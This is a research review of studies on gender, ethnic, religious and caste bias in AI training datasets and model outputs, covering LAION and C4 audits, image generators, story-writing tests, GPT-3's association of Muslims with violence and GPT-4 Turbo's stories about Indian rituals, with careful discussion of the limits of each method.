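Lucy and colleagues found that some filters kept Christian pages at a higher rate than pages overall. When only the highest-scoring tenth of all pages was kept, a filter that measures similarity to Wikipedia kept 19% of the pages in a topic about God and church. A detector of English text kept 21% of those pages and about 32% of the pages by people who called themselves Christian. This doesn't show that the filters favor Christianity over other religions, since the English detector gives high scores to fluent English sentences, which are common in sermons and church newsletters. Still, a dataset built with that detector would contain a larger share of church pages than the web pages it was drawn from.

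### Crime words and the tone of captions

The standard example of a skewed association is between gender and jobs. In *AI Training Sets Fair?*, Kwan and Yang (2025) scored occupations in large image-text datasets by how strongly the accompanying text leaned towards one gender. The scores formed two separate clusters, a feminine one with roles such as nurse and a masculine one with roles such as soldier.

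Girrbach and colleagues looked for a more damaging association in LAION-400M. They searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "criminal", "terrorist" and "arrest", and checked who appeared in the matching pictures. They set aside pictures with a mixed or unclear group and compared each group's share with its usual share of the dataset:

relative change = (share in crime-word pictures − usual share) / usual share

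If a group makes up 4% of the people in the dataset but 12% of those in pictures captioned with a crime word, the relative change is +200%, which means that its share has tripled. Girrbach and colleagues found these changes:

| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
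| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These increases are not directly comparable, because a small group's share can rise by a larger percentage. A group that makes up half of the dataset can at most double its share, while one that makes up 2% could increase its share fiftyfold. The 57% rise for men is therefore a larger shift in the make-up of the pictures than the percentage suggests. But small size cannot explain the whole rise for the Middle Eastern group, since other small groups rose by only 13 to 20%.

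The count also does not distinguish the roles people play in the pictures. A caption containing "arrest" might accompany a photograph of the suspect, the police officer or a protester whom the police released an hour later. Some of the 63 words, such as "battery" and "conviction", also have innocent meanings. The +206% figure therefore does not show that the captions call three times as many Middle Eastern people criminals. A model trained on these pairs could still learn to associate the words with the faces, whatever the person's role or the word's meaning.

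These results also depend on the baseline used. Girrbach and colleagues compared each group with its share of the dataset, not with crime figures. Men make up most of the people arrested in nearly every country, so part of the figure for men may be accurate. No single country's crime statistics would be a sensible baseline for people perceived as Middle Eastern, because the pictures come from all over the world and many probably accompanied news about wars.

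The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. The researchers scored each caption with VADER, a tool that uses a list of positive and negative words, and ignored neutral captions. The score was negative for 33% of captions for pictures of men and 21% for pictures of women. For people perceived as Middle Eastern, it was 40%, the highest of any ethnic group. However, a word list cannot distinguish hostility from bad news, so a sympathetic caption about the victims of a bombing would score badly because of the word "bombing". The scores are therefore better evidence of the kind of news a group appears in than of the caption writers' attitudes.

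Captions accompanying pictures of women were more positive on average, but a hate-speech detector also gave them consistently higher scores. Much of the high-scoring text was sexual. The detector's developers had trained it to find hatred of women and immigrants in particular, so it may have missed hostile captions about men. Even so, pleasant words about weddings and flowers can make the average positive and hide a smaller amount of degrading text.

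### Topics, and why ethnicity is only a proxy for religion

To find the topics tied to each group, Girrbach and colleagues first had a model write a description of every person in the dataset. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break data down into recurring features, to find patterns in the 200 million descriptions, and matched the patterns to a list of 2,392 topics. They then measured how strongly each topic went with each combination of gender and ethnicity, using pointwise mutual information:

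PMI = log [P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic))]

The result is zero if the group and the topic appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often.

For men perceived as Middle Eastern, Islam had the highest score, followed by firearms and weapons. Military service, military equipment and drought were also in the top 20. For women perceived as Middle Eastern, Islam again came first, followed by freedom of religion and religious discrimination. This does not mean that Islam and weapons appear in the same pictures, since both topics would score highly for the group even if some photographs showed men at prayer and others showed soldiers. A model could still link the two topics through the group, by the indirect route described in the previous section.

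The lists also contain some of the few direct associations with economic status. "Poverty" and "poverty and hunger" were among the top 20 topics for Black women. The list for White men included business and finance, management and financial advice. The list for Southeast Asian men included the labour market, waste management and workplace safety. The list for White women included familiar gender associations, such as pregnancy, weddings and beauty pageants.

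These topics come from machine-written descriptions, not the original captions, so the model that wrote the descriptions could have added its own associations. Girrbach and colleagues found crime words in only 0.1 to 0.3% of the descriptions, but the words were twice as common for people perceived as Middle Eastern as for White people, and nearly three times as common for men as for women. The researchers could not fully separate the model's bias from what was in the pictures. The matching of topics also produced some clear errors. For example, the programming language Java scored highly for Southeast Asians because the topic list had no entry for the Indonesian island.

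The Middle Eastern category doesn't follow religious lines, so its results shouldn't be read as measurements of how the dataset treats Muslims. Its training examples came from captions that mentioned countries from Morocco to Iran, including Armenia, Georgia and Cyprus, where most people are Christian. Judaism and the Torah appear on the topic list for Middle Eastern men, and Hanukkah appears on the list for Middle Eastern women. Islam is also on the list for South Asian men, along with Hinduism, Sikhism and Jainism.

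The proxy also misses most Muslims, because the countries with the largest Muslim populations are in South and Southeast Asia. The South Asian and Southeast Asian groups had increases of only 13% and 20% with crime words. These figures might be higher if the dataset linked crime to Muslims everywhere, although both groups include hundreds of millions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians, who would dilute the effect. The evidence fits a prejudice against people who look Middle Eastern better than it fits a uniform prejudice against Muslims. A better test of religion would search the captions for words such as "Muslim", "mosque" and "church" and measure what accompanies them.

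### Hateful text and the filters that remove it

Birhane and colleagues found in 2023 that hateful text was more common in the larger of two LAION datasets, according to a summary by Girrbach and colleagues. Birhane's team ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12 million from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and measured the share that scored above a threshold. One pair of datasets can't prove that growth caused the increase, but the result contradicts some developers' hope that size alone would dilute the worst content. Girrbach and colleagues later ran the same kind of detector on all of LAION-400M and also found far more hateful captions than aggressive ones or ones aimed at a particular person or group.

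Removing such text can make a dataset less reliable in other ways. Dodge and colleagues examined pages that had been removed from C4 because they contained words on a list of obscenities. They sorted 100,000 of these pages into groups by topic, and only 31% were in groups that were mainly sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", than mentions of racial or ethnic groups. They read 50 deleted pages that mentioned these two words, and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

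The list also removed pages in some dialects more often than others. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model built from 60 million tweets and census data about where their authors lived. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model may misclassify web pages, which differ from tweets, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. A word list removes a page containing a listed slur whether members of a group use it among themselves or an outsider uses it against them.

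Many later datasets rely on trained classifiers instead of word lists, but the problem remains. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters, rules and classifiers for harmful text and found that they removed more mentions of women than of men. This could happen even if the filters worked perfectly, because so much degrading text is about women.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* found that quality filters left most of the harmful text in place, so they cannot replace harm filters. They also removed more mentions of men than of women, the opposite of what harm filters did. The removal of harmful content could not explain this pattern. A developer who uses both kinds of filter could therefore end up with a different gender balance from one who uses either alone. Lucy and colleagues tested their ten filters one at a time, so their results do not show the effect of a full series of filters.

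### Connecting a skewed dataset to a model

Dodge and colleagues also tried to connect the contents of C4 with a model's behaviour. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, which Google had pretrained on C4. Each of their 294,000 questions compared two of 15 ethnic groups. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman were taking a class together, and the model had to choose which was a bad driver, though nothing in the question indicated the answer. "Jewish" was among the groups the model treated most favourably, and "Arab" was among those it treated least favourably.

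They then searched C4 for words with a positive or negative tone in the same paragraph as each group's name. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs containing "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in paragraphs containing "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points was smaller in articles from the New York Times, at 4.5 points, and absent in articles from Al Jazeera.

The model's preference matches the difference in tone in C4, but other explanations are possible. Dodge and colleagues compared the text about only two groups, which they chose because the model's answers about them were so extreme. A stronger test would check whether tone in C4 predicts the model's ranking of all 15 groups. UnifiedQA was also trained further on questions and answers, and could have learned the preference from them. Because the test questions forced the model to choose, a very slight preference could have decided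 thousands of answers.

Raw counts can also mislead because a model may not see all of its data equally often. Kuntz and Silva note that OpenAI repeated the sources it considered better during GPT-3's training, so a page from one source could influence the model more than a page from another. An auditor who counts each page once would miss this. For images, Girrbach and colleagues also compared gender counts in LAION-400M with the behaviour of models, but their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words they tested with people who were not White. The +206% figure for crime words therefore describes only the dataset, and nobody can infer from it how often an image generator will draw a criminal as Middle Eastern.

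Dodge and colleagues say they did not show that C4's tone caused the model's answers, because doing so would require changing the training data. They suggest developers could reduce the bias by choosing websites with smaller gaps in tone, but doubt this method could control many kinds of bias at once.

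## Tests of model outputs: gender

Unlike audits of training data, output tests examine what trained models write and draw when a prompt does not specify gender. The tests alone cannot show what caused a skew, but some results are stronger evidence than others that it came from the training data.

### Occupations in four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, examined whether newer image models are less biased than older ones. They prompted four versions of Stable Diffusion for images of 20 occupations, using five wordings for each, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". DeepFace, a program that analyses faces, labelled 76.4% of the 8,000 images as men.

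The two reference distributions were an even gender split and the US workforce in 2023. In the workforce data, women's shares of the 20 occupations average almost exactly 50%, so the overall shortfall of women is about the same against either distribution.

| Model | Images labelled as men | Average distance from an even split | Average shortfall of women against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
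| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

Gender balance did not improve steadily from one version to the next. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew the fewest men, but its average distance from an even split was about the same as version 1.5's, because some occupations moved closer to an even split and others moved further away. In the ten historically female occupations, men's share fell from 65.5% in SDXL to 45.2%. In the ten historically male ones it hardly changed, from about 96% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from about 30 to 50 percentage points. Pilots went from 80–88% male in the earlier versions to 98%.

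All four are older open models, so these figures are weak evidence about current commercial systems. Gupta and Brown ran every version at a guidance scale of 7.5. Guidance affects gender shares, possibly differently in each model, so other settings could change the ranking.

The workforce comparison is evidence that the models do not simply reflect society. Women are 82% of American social workers but 22% of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. For teachers, the figures are 74% and 17%. Either the training images differ from the workforce, or training, sampling or prompt wording added the difference. Counts from LAION correlate with the output of image models, but Gupta and Brown did not examine training data.

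### What automatic gender labels can get wrong

Most tests of image models depend on automatic labels. In Gupta and Brown's test, one of them checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace's gender labels on 48. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%. DeepFace's developers trained it mainly on real photographs, not generated ones, and it labels every face as either a man or a woman. Gupta and Brown also switched off the option that makes it reject pictures without a detectable face, so it may have assigned a gender to some figures whose gender was unclear.

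Such errors skew the totals most when they go mainly in one direction. If the 8,000 images really showed equal numbers of men and women, and DeepFace never mistook a man for a woman, it would have had to label 53% of the women as men to report 76.4% men. The hand check makes an error rate that high very unlikely, so labelling errors can't plausibly explain the overall male majority.

Another of the paper's headline results is more sensitive to labelling errors. DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the images of historically female occupations as men. If it mistook 15% of the women in those images for men, the true split would be even. Fewer than 8% of the images would then be mislabelled, an error rate that a sample of 50 can't rule out. Even then, the images would underrepresent women, who hold about 81% of these jobs on average.

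Some evidence suggests that labelling errors fall unevenly between women and men. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, told image models which gender to draw, so they knew what the label should be. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Claude never gave the opposite gender, but it labelled 13% of the requested women "unclear", compared with 1% of the men. A test that discarded unclear pictures at those rates would measure an even split as 47% women. The problem varies by labeller, since two others, Gemini and CLIP, agreed with each other on at least 94% of the images from every generator.

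### Everyday scenes

Most tests of image models cover only occupations. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), from the group that audited LAION-400M, used 3,217 prompts about ordinary life. These covered 1,405 activities that American crowd workers had reported doing, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The researchers varied the opening words, such as "a person", "someone" or "a colleague", and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five open models (two versions of Flux and three recent versions of Stable Diffusion).

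Their labelling was more careful than a single pass with DeepFace. They cut each person out of the picture before asking a vision-language model for the gender, so that a background such as a kitchen or garage would influence the answer less. The model's labels matched human labels almost perfectly on a set of images. The researchers then dropped every picture that had no clear gender or that showed both men and women. This removed 29% of the 3.2 million images overall, but 36% of those for objects and only 6% of those for occupations. The results therefore leave out mixed-gender couples and groups, which may be common in some scenes.

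The models drew more men than women overall, especially in prompts about places and occupations. The exceptions matched gender stereotypes. Women made up 88% of the people looking after babies, 85% of those doing crafts, 83% of those shopping, 68% of those doing laundry and 66% of those washing dishes. They made up 8% of the people repairing cars and 3% of those mowing lawns. Their share was 34% in prompts about ordinary work and 24% in prompts about money in general, such as worrying about it.

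For occupations, Girrbach and colleagues compared the pictures with US workforce figures and found that the models often exaggerated existing imbalances. No comparable statistics exist for most of the other prompts, so they compared those pictures with an even split and with studies of who does which chores. Those studies suggest that men do mow more lawns, so part of the skew towards men in pictures of mowing may be accurate. But women made up only 9% of the gamers in the pictures, and research that the team cites describes the idea that most gamers are male as more of a stereotype than a fact.

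The five models produced broadly similar gender ratios, perhaps because they learned from similar web pictures. But their shared basic design could also explain the similarity, and the study did not compare the outputs with any training captions. Many of the activities are simple phrases, so researchers could look for a closer link between captions and outputs by searching for those phrases in an open dataset.

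### Two commercial image generators

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts that specified only a human being, generating 400 photorealistic images per model for each prompt. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of Gemini's images as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men. This difference suggests that web data alone does not determine a model's default person, because large commercial systems would then be expected to lean the same way.

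| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Both models' outputs were far from an even split between men and women, the reference distribution used here. GPT Image 1.5 drew almost no women for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone", so an auditor who had tried only one of these prompts could have reported either a male or a female default. Balestri reports no human check of DeepFace's gender labels, but a lean towards one gender in the labelling could not explain why the two models differed so much. If DeepFace tends to mistake women for men, Gemini's true share of women was even higher than reported.

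Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male-dominated data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to the uncurated web. Neither company has released its data, so this is a guess. Different datasets, preference training or hidden changes to the prompt could also produce the contrast. The result shows that a commercial model can default to female, so male-dominated web data doesn't by itself determine a model's default. It applies to the versions available in January 2026, and either company may have changed its model since.

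### Stories about animals

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) tested six language models for gender bias in stories about animals. It used animals because developers have probably paid less attention to them than to doctors and nurses, whom chatbots have long made male and female respectively. The University of Washington team asked each model to continue a story in which an animal of unstated gender announces that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. They collected 23,800 continuations about seven animals in four settings, and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the main character. The software did well when checked against 200 stories that the team had labelled by hand.

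Their human baseline was 1,327 continuations of nearly the same prompt, which Walsh and journalists at *The Pudding*, an online magazine, had collected from readers in an earlier project. Those readers saw only the river version, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories.

| Stories | Neutral pronoun or none | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
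| Six models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Six models, all four settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |

In the river stories, the models made the animal male less often than people did, but they made it female only about a fifth as often. Among characters with a gender, 92% were male in the models' stories and 75% in the human ones. The readers were not a representative sample, and their instructions were slightly different, but neither seems likely to explain a gap this large.

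Copying from children's books does not explain the shortage of female characters well either. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes Walsh's earlier count of animal characters in 300 popular children's books. Most kinds of animal were usually male, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. In the models' stories, 96% of birds were gender-neutral, and only 7% of cats were female, the highest female share for any animal. If the models had only copied books like these, many more of their cats and birds should have been female.

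According to UW News, Walsh hypothesizes that companies steer their models towards neutral language to avoid gender bias. That could remove female characters while leaving many male ones. Differences between the models fit this idea. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories and the older GPT-4o in 40.2%, although both come from OpenAI. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so in only 11.5% and avoided gender in 85.3%. Temperature made little difference, so it is unlikely to be the cause. But Finkley and colleagues tested only finished models, and they point out that different pretraining data could also explain the differences. Testing a base model alongside its chatbot would separate the two explanations, because post-training can change gender shares considerably.

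### Concepts that merely appear in the scene

Models can also infer a person's gender from details that have nothing to do with that person. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) compared two kinds of sentence. In one, someone engages with a stereotyped thing, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store." In the other, the thing is only nearby, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." They asked models for the person's likely gender in each case. Shopping for cosmetics is weak evidence that someone is a woman, and walking past the store is almost no evidence at all.

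The researchers used 124 stereotyped concepts, from nail salons and ballet to hardware stores and rugby. They tested nine models: four small open base models, the post-trained versions of those four, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared each model's answers with its own answers to matched control sentences, such as "Someone was walking down the street." When a female-associated concept was merely present, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across male and female concepts together, mere presence had 73% of the effect of direct engagement.

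The same pattern appeared in questions unrelated to gender. After "Henry likes koalas", models' answers about Michael's favourite food moved closer in meaning to koalas. Words already in the prompt make related words more likely, and gender stereotypes are one result. The finding suggests that the models are not reasoning, even badly, about the person.

This experiment provides the most direct evidence here from text that pretraining contributes to gender bias. For the four base models, Chen and colleagues skipped the question about gender and measured the probabilities of the next word immediately after the first sentence. A concept's mere presence almost doubled the odds of words for the stereotyped gender relative to words for the other gender. For example, mentioning the cosmetics store favored "She". These models had not been through post-training, so raters and example answers cannot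 have created the effect. The researchers also checked each concept against GloVe, an older system that represents words as lists of numbers based on how often they occur together in text. All 124 concepts were associated with the expected gender.

GloVe and the nine models were trained on different datasets, so this check shows that the associations exist in ordinary text but not that any particular model learned them there. The control sentences, which used gender-neutral concepts such as a coffee shop, also moved the base models slightly towards female words, so part of the increase for female concepts may come from the wording. The question also asked for a likely gender, so the models may have made guesses that they might never make when writing freely.

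### Men working, women posing

A picture can follow a gender stereotype even when the user specifies the person's gender, and counting men and women can't detect this. Chakraborty and colleagues asked four open image models for "a man working as" each of 20 occupations, including engineer and chef, and then for a woman in the same job. Each picture showed one person, and both pictures in a pair began from the same random noise, so only the gender word differed. The researchers therefore compared each woman with the matching man, not with the workforce.

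A vision-language model, instructed never to mention gender, described every picture. In all four generators, the women were less often doing the job or looking down at their work, and more often idle or posing for the camera. The men were more likely to hold the tools, such as the firefighter's hose or the judge's gavel. The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, since men and women both simply posed without one. It tended to be larger in jobs where women are rare.

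The size of the gap depended on which model wrote the descriptions. In one model's descriptions of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, women were performing a task 6 percentage points less often than men. In another's, the difference was 19 points. Something similar happens in text when the gender is fixed. *Biased Tales*, by Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, found 55% more attributes related to appearance in model-written children's stories with a girl as the main character than in those with a boy.

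Chakraborty's team also found that the gap forms early, when image models settle the layout of a picture. Most of the difference between the man's picture and the woman's was in place after the first 10 to 25% of the noise-removal steps. When the researchers averaged the "man" and "woman" predictions during the early steps and then followed the original request, they removed 58 to 72% of the posture and activity differences that came with the job. This required no retraining, so developers can reduce a bias without changing the data, though the data may still be its source. The pattern would be unsurprising if the web has many photographs of men at work and of women smiling at the camera, but the study did not count poses in any training set.

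### Age, and the closest link to source material

Across 20 occupations and four generators, the woman in the same pictures was also younger on average than the man in 79 of 80 combinations, though nobody had requested an age difference. The average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 in another. In three of the four generators, the gap widened as the job's pay rose.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports a similar pattern in online images. The researchers collected Google Images results for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and hired people to judge the gender and age of the faces. Women looked younger than men. The gap also appeared among celebrities whose real ages are public, so the judges' mistakes don't fully explain it. In pictures from the film database IMDb, the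 women were 6.5 years younger on average. Three image collections built for machine learning showed the gap too.

The study compared the images with the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. In service and production jobs, women were older than men in every census year examined, but younger in Google Images. The age gap in the images also tended to be larger in better-paid occupations. This correlation was weak (0.11), but it was in the same direction as the one in the generated pictures.

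In GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, the more strongly a social category was linked with men, the more strongly it was linked with old age (correlation 0.87). GPT-2 was not post-trained as a chatbot, so it probably learned this association from the web pages in its training data.

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested ChatGPT, using the GPT-4o mini model in June 2024. They requested 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, varying only the job and the applicant's name. They matched the male and female names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. ChatGPT made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When the researchers gave no name and let ChatGPT choose the applicant's gender, the women were still 1.3 years younger.

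ChatGPT also scored the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, but the effect was tiny, with twenty extra years adding about one point on average. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

This study comes closer than the others to connecting outputs with source material, because it found the same distortion in online pictures, in a model trained on web text and in a chatbot's writing. The census comparison makes it unlikely that all three simply reflected the workforce. But Google Images is not ChatGPT's training data, and the researchers could not inspect the text ChatGPT was trained on. Guilbeault told Reese (2025), in *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*, that the causal explanation "is likely complex". A more direct test would record the ages of men and women in each occupation in an open model's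 training text, then check whether the résumés the model writes show the same pattern.

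## Tests of model outputs: religion and caste

Tests for religious bias take several forms because a story can easily leave a character's religion unstated, whereas a pronoun reveals gender. Some researchers name a religion in the prompt and check whether the model links it with something hostile, such as violence. Others don't specify a religion and count how often the model defaults to the majority faith. A few recent tests check whether the model leaves religion out of answers where people might expect it.

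These patterns could have different causes. Hostile association could come from a prejudiced dataset. A default majority could come from an unreliable dataset that has too little text about smaller groups, even if every page in it is respectful. Omission could also come from missing text, but a company could introduce it in post-training even if the pretraining data had no faults.

### Muslims and violence in GPT-3

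Abid, Farooqi and Zou ran the best-known test of hostile association in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021). They had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. The phrase sounds like the start of a joke, but 66 of the completions contained violent words such as "shooting" or "bomb". For Christians, the figure was 13 to 15%. The weapons and settings varied, so the model wasn't just repeating a few memorised headlines.

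"Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models" reports that GPT-3 completed the analogy "Audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. With "Jewish" in place of "Muslim", it answered "money" 5% of the time. None of the other five groups tested had a stereotype as frequent as the one for Muslims.

Abid and colleagues used a crude test for violence. They searched for a list of words and parts of words that included "shot" and "ax", so a story about two shots of vodka would have counted as violent. But such errors could occur with any religion in the prompt, and they are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

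Completions stayed violent even when the prompt said that the two Muslims had walked into a mosque to worship peacefully. Starting the prompt with a compliment, such as "Muslims are hard-working", reduced the violence more. Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%. With the six most effective adjectives it fell to 20%, still above the rate for Christians. The compliments seem to have worked mainly by changing the subject, as "calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" was among the most effective because it turned the stories towards money and expensive meals.

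This version of GPT-3 had not yet been trained on human preferences, and Abid and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The association therefore very probably came from pretraining, but the test can't show which text was responsible. The model could have learned it from hostile pages about Muslims, or from accurate news reports if the dataset mentioned Muslims mostly in coverage of wars and attacks. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists the ten words the model most favoured for each religion, but those lists also describe its outputs, not its training text.

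### What remained after post-training

OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on human ratings to make it less toxic and biased, and called the result the Instruct series. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) tested whether these models still associated Muslims with violence. They pre-registered their experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

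The researchers first ran the original prompt and a one-person version of it for Muslims, Christians and Hindus. Only about 3% of the completions for Muslims were violent, and none for the other groups were. They then replaced the religious labels with made-up names that combined common first and last names from each religion, as in "Ayman Elamin walked into a". In a third set of prompts, they used the names of American celebrities known for something other than violence.

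| Prompt | Completions | Violent, Muslim | Violent, Christian | Violent, Hindu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious label | 600 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Common names | 480 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Celebrity names | 480 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

These counts include only completions in which the person in the prompt committed a violent crime, so they are not directly comparable with the original 66%. Hemmatian and Varshney had found that in 27% of violent completions that person was not the perpetrator, and that in another 16% it was unclear whether the act was criminal. Even if the same shares were removed from the 2021 results, about 38% of completions would still count as violent, so the drop to 3% was mostly real.

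Common names raised the odds of a violent completion about eightfold. Some of this increase is probably unrelated to religion, because a full name followed by "walked into a" resembles the first line of a crime report, and violence also increased for Christian and Hindu names. The evidence of bias is the difference between the groups. Bombs and terrorism appeared only in the completions about Muslims, while armed robbery was about equally common for all three religions. But the numbers are small, and a name also suggests ethnicity and nationality. The model may have associated violence with being Arab or Pakistani more than with being Muslim, much as crime words in image captions were associated with people perceived as Middle Eastern.

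The celebrity results suggest that information about a person can weaken the stereotype. GPT-3 sometimes used a celebrity's real career, for example by describing a television journalist visiting a newspaper office. Another completion correctly identified a man as a journalist but described him carrying a bomb into a hospital.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the work with 2,160 completions from the Instruct series and also tested ChatGPT. When prompts used common names, ChatGPT and the Instruct series produced violent completions at similar rates. When prompts used explicit religious labels, ChatGPT was much more biased than the Instruct series but less biased than the original GPT-3.

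These results may mean that post-training taught the model to be careful with the word "Muslim" but left the underlying association with violence in place. A name that suggests the religion could then still trigger that association. Alternatively, post-training may have reduced violent writing of every kind, leaving too few violent responses to prompts with explicit religious labels for a bias to be visible. Both explanations assume that the association began in pretraining, and both imply that a model that shows little bias with one kind of prompt may show more with another. ChatGPT's stronger bias is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have changed both the pretraining and the post-training data between the two models.

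Comparable evidence about newer models is scarce. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, designed a test of six of them, but they label the numbers in their main results table "illustrative placeholders", so the paper can't yet show how biased those models are. *Religious Bias Landscape in Language and Text-to-Image Models* (Abrar, Oeshy and colleagues, 2025) examines bias in pictures as well as text, and covers methods of reducing it. Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, cite it among studies in which models associated Islam with violence and terrorism. Religious bias is harder to test in pictures than in text because a picture usually shows religion only through clothes, buildings or objects, and many believers have none of these on or around them.

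### Stories about Indian rituals

The most detailed test of whether models treat the majority as the default concerns India. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Odisha and Tamil Nadu. They chose these events because Indian families usually mark them with rituals that reveal religion and often caste, an inherited social rank that began in Hinduism but also exists among Indians of other religions.

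Half of the prompts requested a 500-word story about the ritual. The other half also told the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. Each prompt had three versions. In the baseline version, the model wrote each story without seeing its earlier ones. The other two versions showed the model its earlier stories and requested either "another" story or "a different" one. The researchers generated 100 stories for every combination of prompt, ritual and state.

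They then read the stories and identified religion from details such as Vedic chants or a mosque, leaving out about 8% that were unclear. For caste, they looked up each name in government lists of the groups eligible for affirmative action: Scheduled Castes, which include Dalits; Scheduled Tribes, which are communities outside the caste system; and Other Backward Classes, a large set of disadvantaged middle castes. Everyone else belongs to the General Castes, which have the highest social standing. They used each state's population in the 2011 census as the reference distribution.

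The baseline stories overrepresented General Castes. In stories about death rituals, their share exceeded their share of the population by 57 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and by 23 points in Tamil Nadu, the smallest gap. In stories about births, the gap ranged from 34 points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. The baseline stories about deaths also used words like "respected" and "revered" more often than the later versions did.

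Asking for variety had mixed effects. When the researchers requested "another" birth story, General Castes fell below their real share in Rajasthan and Odisha but stayed above it in the other two states. Asking for "a different" story brought the results for Rajasthan close to census figures, but General Castes were still overrepresented by 43 percentage points in the birth stories for Uttar Pradesh.

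Requests for variety had less effect on religion. Hindus were overrepresented in the baseline stories for every state and ritual, and the requests made little difference in three of the four states. In Odisha, they produced more stories from outside Hinduism, but these were mostly about tribal rituals and seldom about Muslims. About 22% of Odisha's population belongs to tribal communities. The stories often described a ritual as "tribal" without naming a tribe.

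### Whether the majority takes all

Seth and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo has a "winner-take-all" tendency, in which even a slight majority in the training data dominates the output. If so, adding more varied data might not help much. They point out that Muslims make up 14% of India's population and that plenty of digital text is by or about them, so a lack of data seems unlikely to explain their near-absence from the stories.

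The evidence can't establish amplification, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4 Turbo's training data, and Seth and colleagues acknowledge that they use the census as a rough substitute. A large gap between the stories and the census would show amplification only if the training text resembled the census, and it may not. The relevant text is also only the part that resembles a request for a story about "a wedding ritual from Rajasthan", rather than everything written about Indian Muslims. Writers may use such general phrases mostly for Hindu weddings and specify "a Muslim wedding" when they describe a Muslim one. In that case, a model could reproduce the patterns in its data accurately and still write almost only Hindu stories.

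Sampling is also an unlikely cause. Seth and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model's tendency to produce the most likely text, but they used a temperature of 1, which does not by itself favour the majority. If GPT-4 Turbo had given a Muslim setting a probability of 14%, about 14 in every 100 stories would have had one, and the chance of getting none would have been less than one in a million. The model's probabilities must therefore have been skewed before sampling.

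GPT-4 Turbo has been through post-training, which could have caused some of that skew. Raters who prefer conventional stories can enlarge a majority without meaning to. Under the preference-training formula given earlier, a score advantage of β for Hindu stories would raise an 86% majority to 94%. Running the same prompts on a base model would show whether the skew was already present after pretraining.

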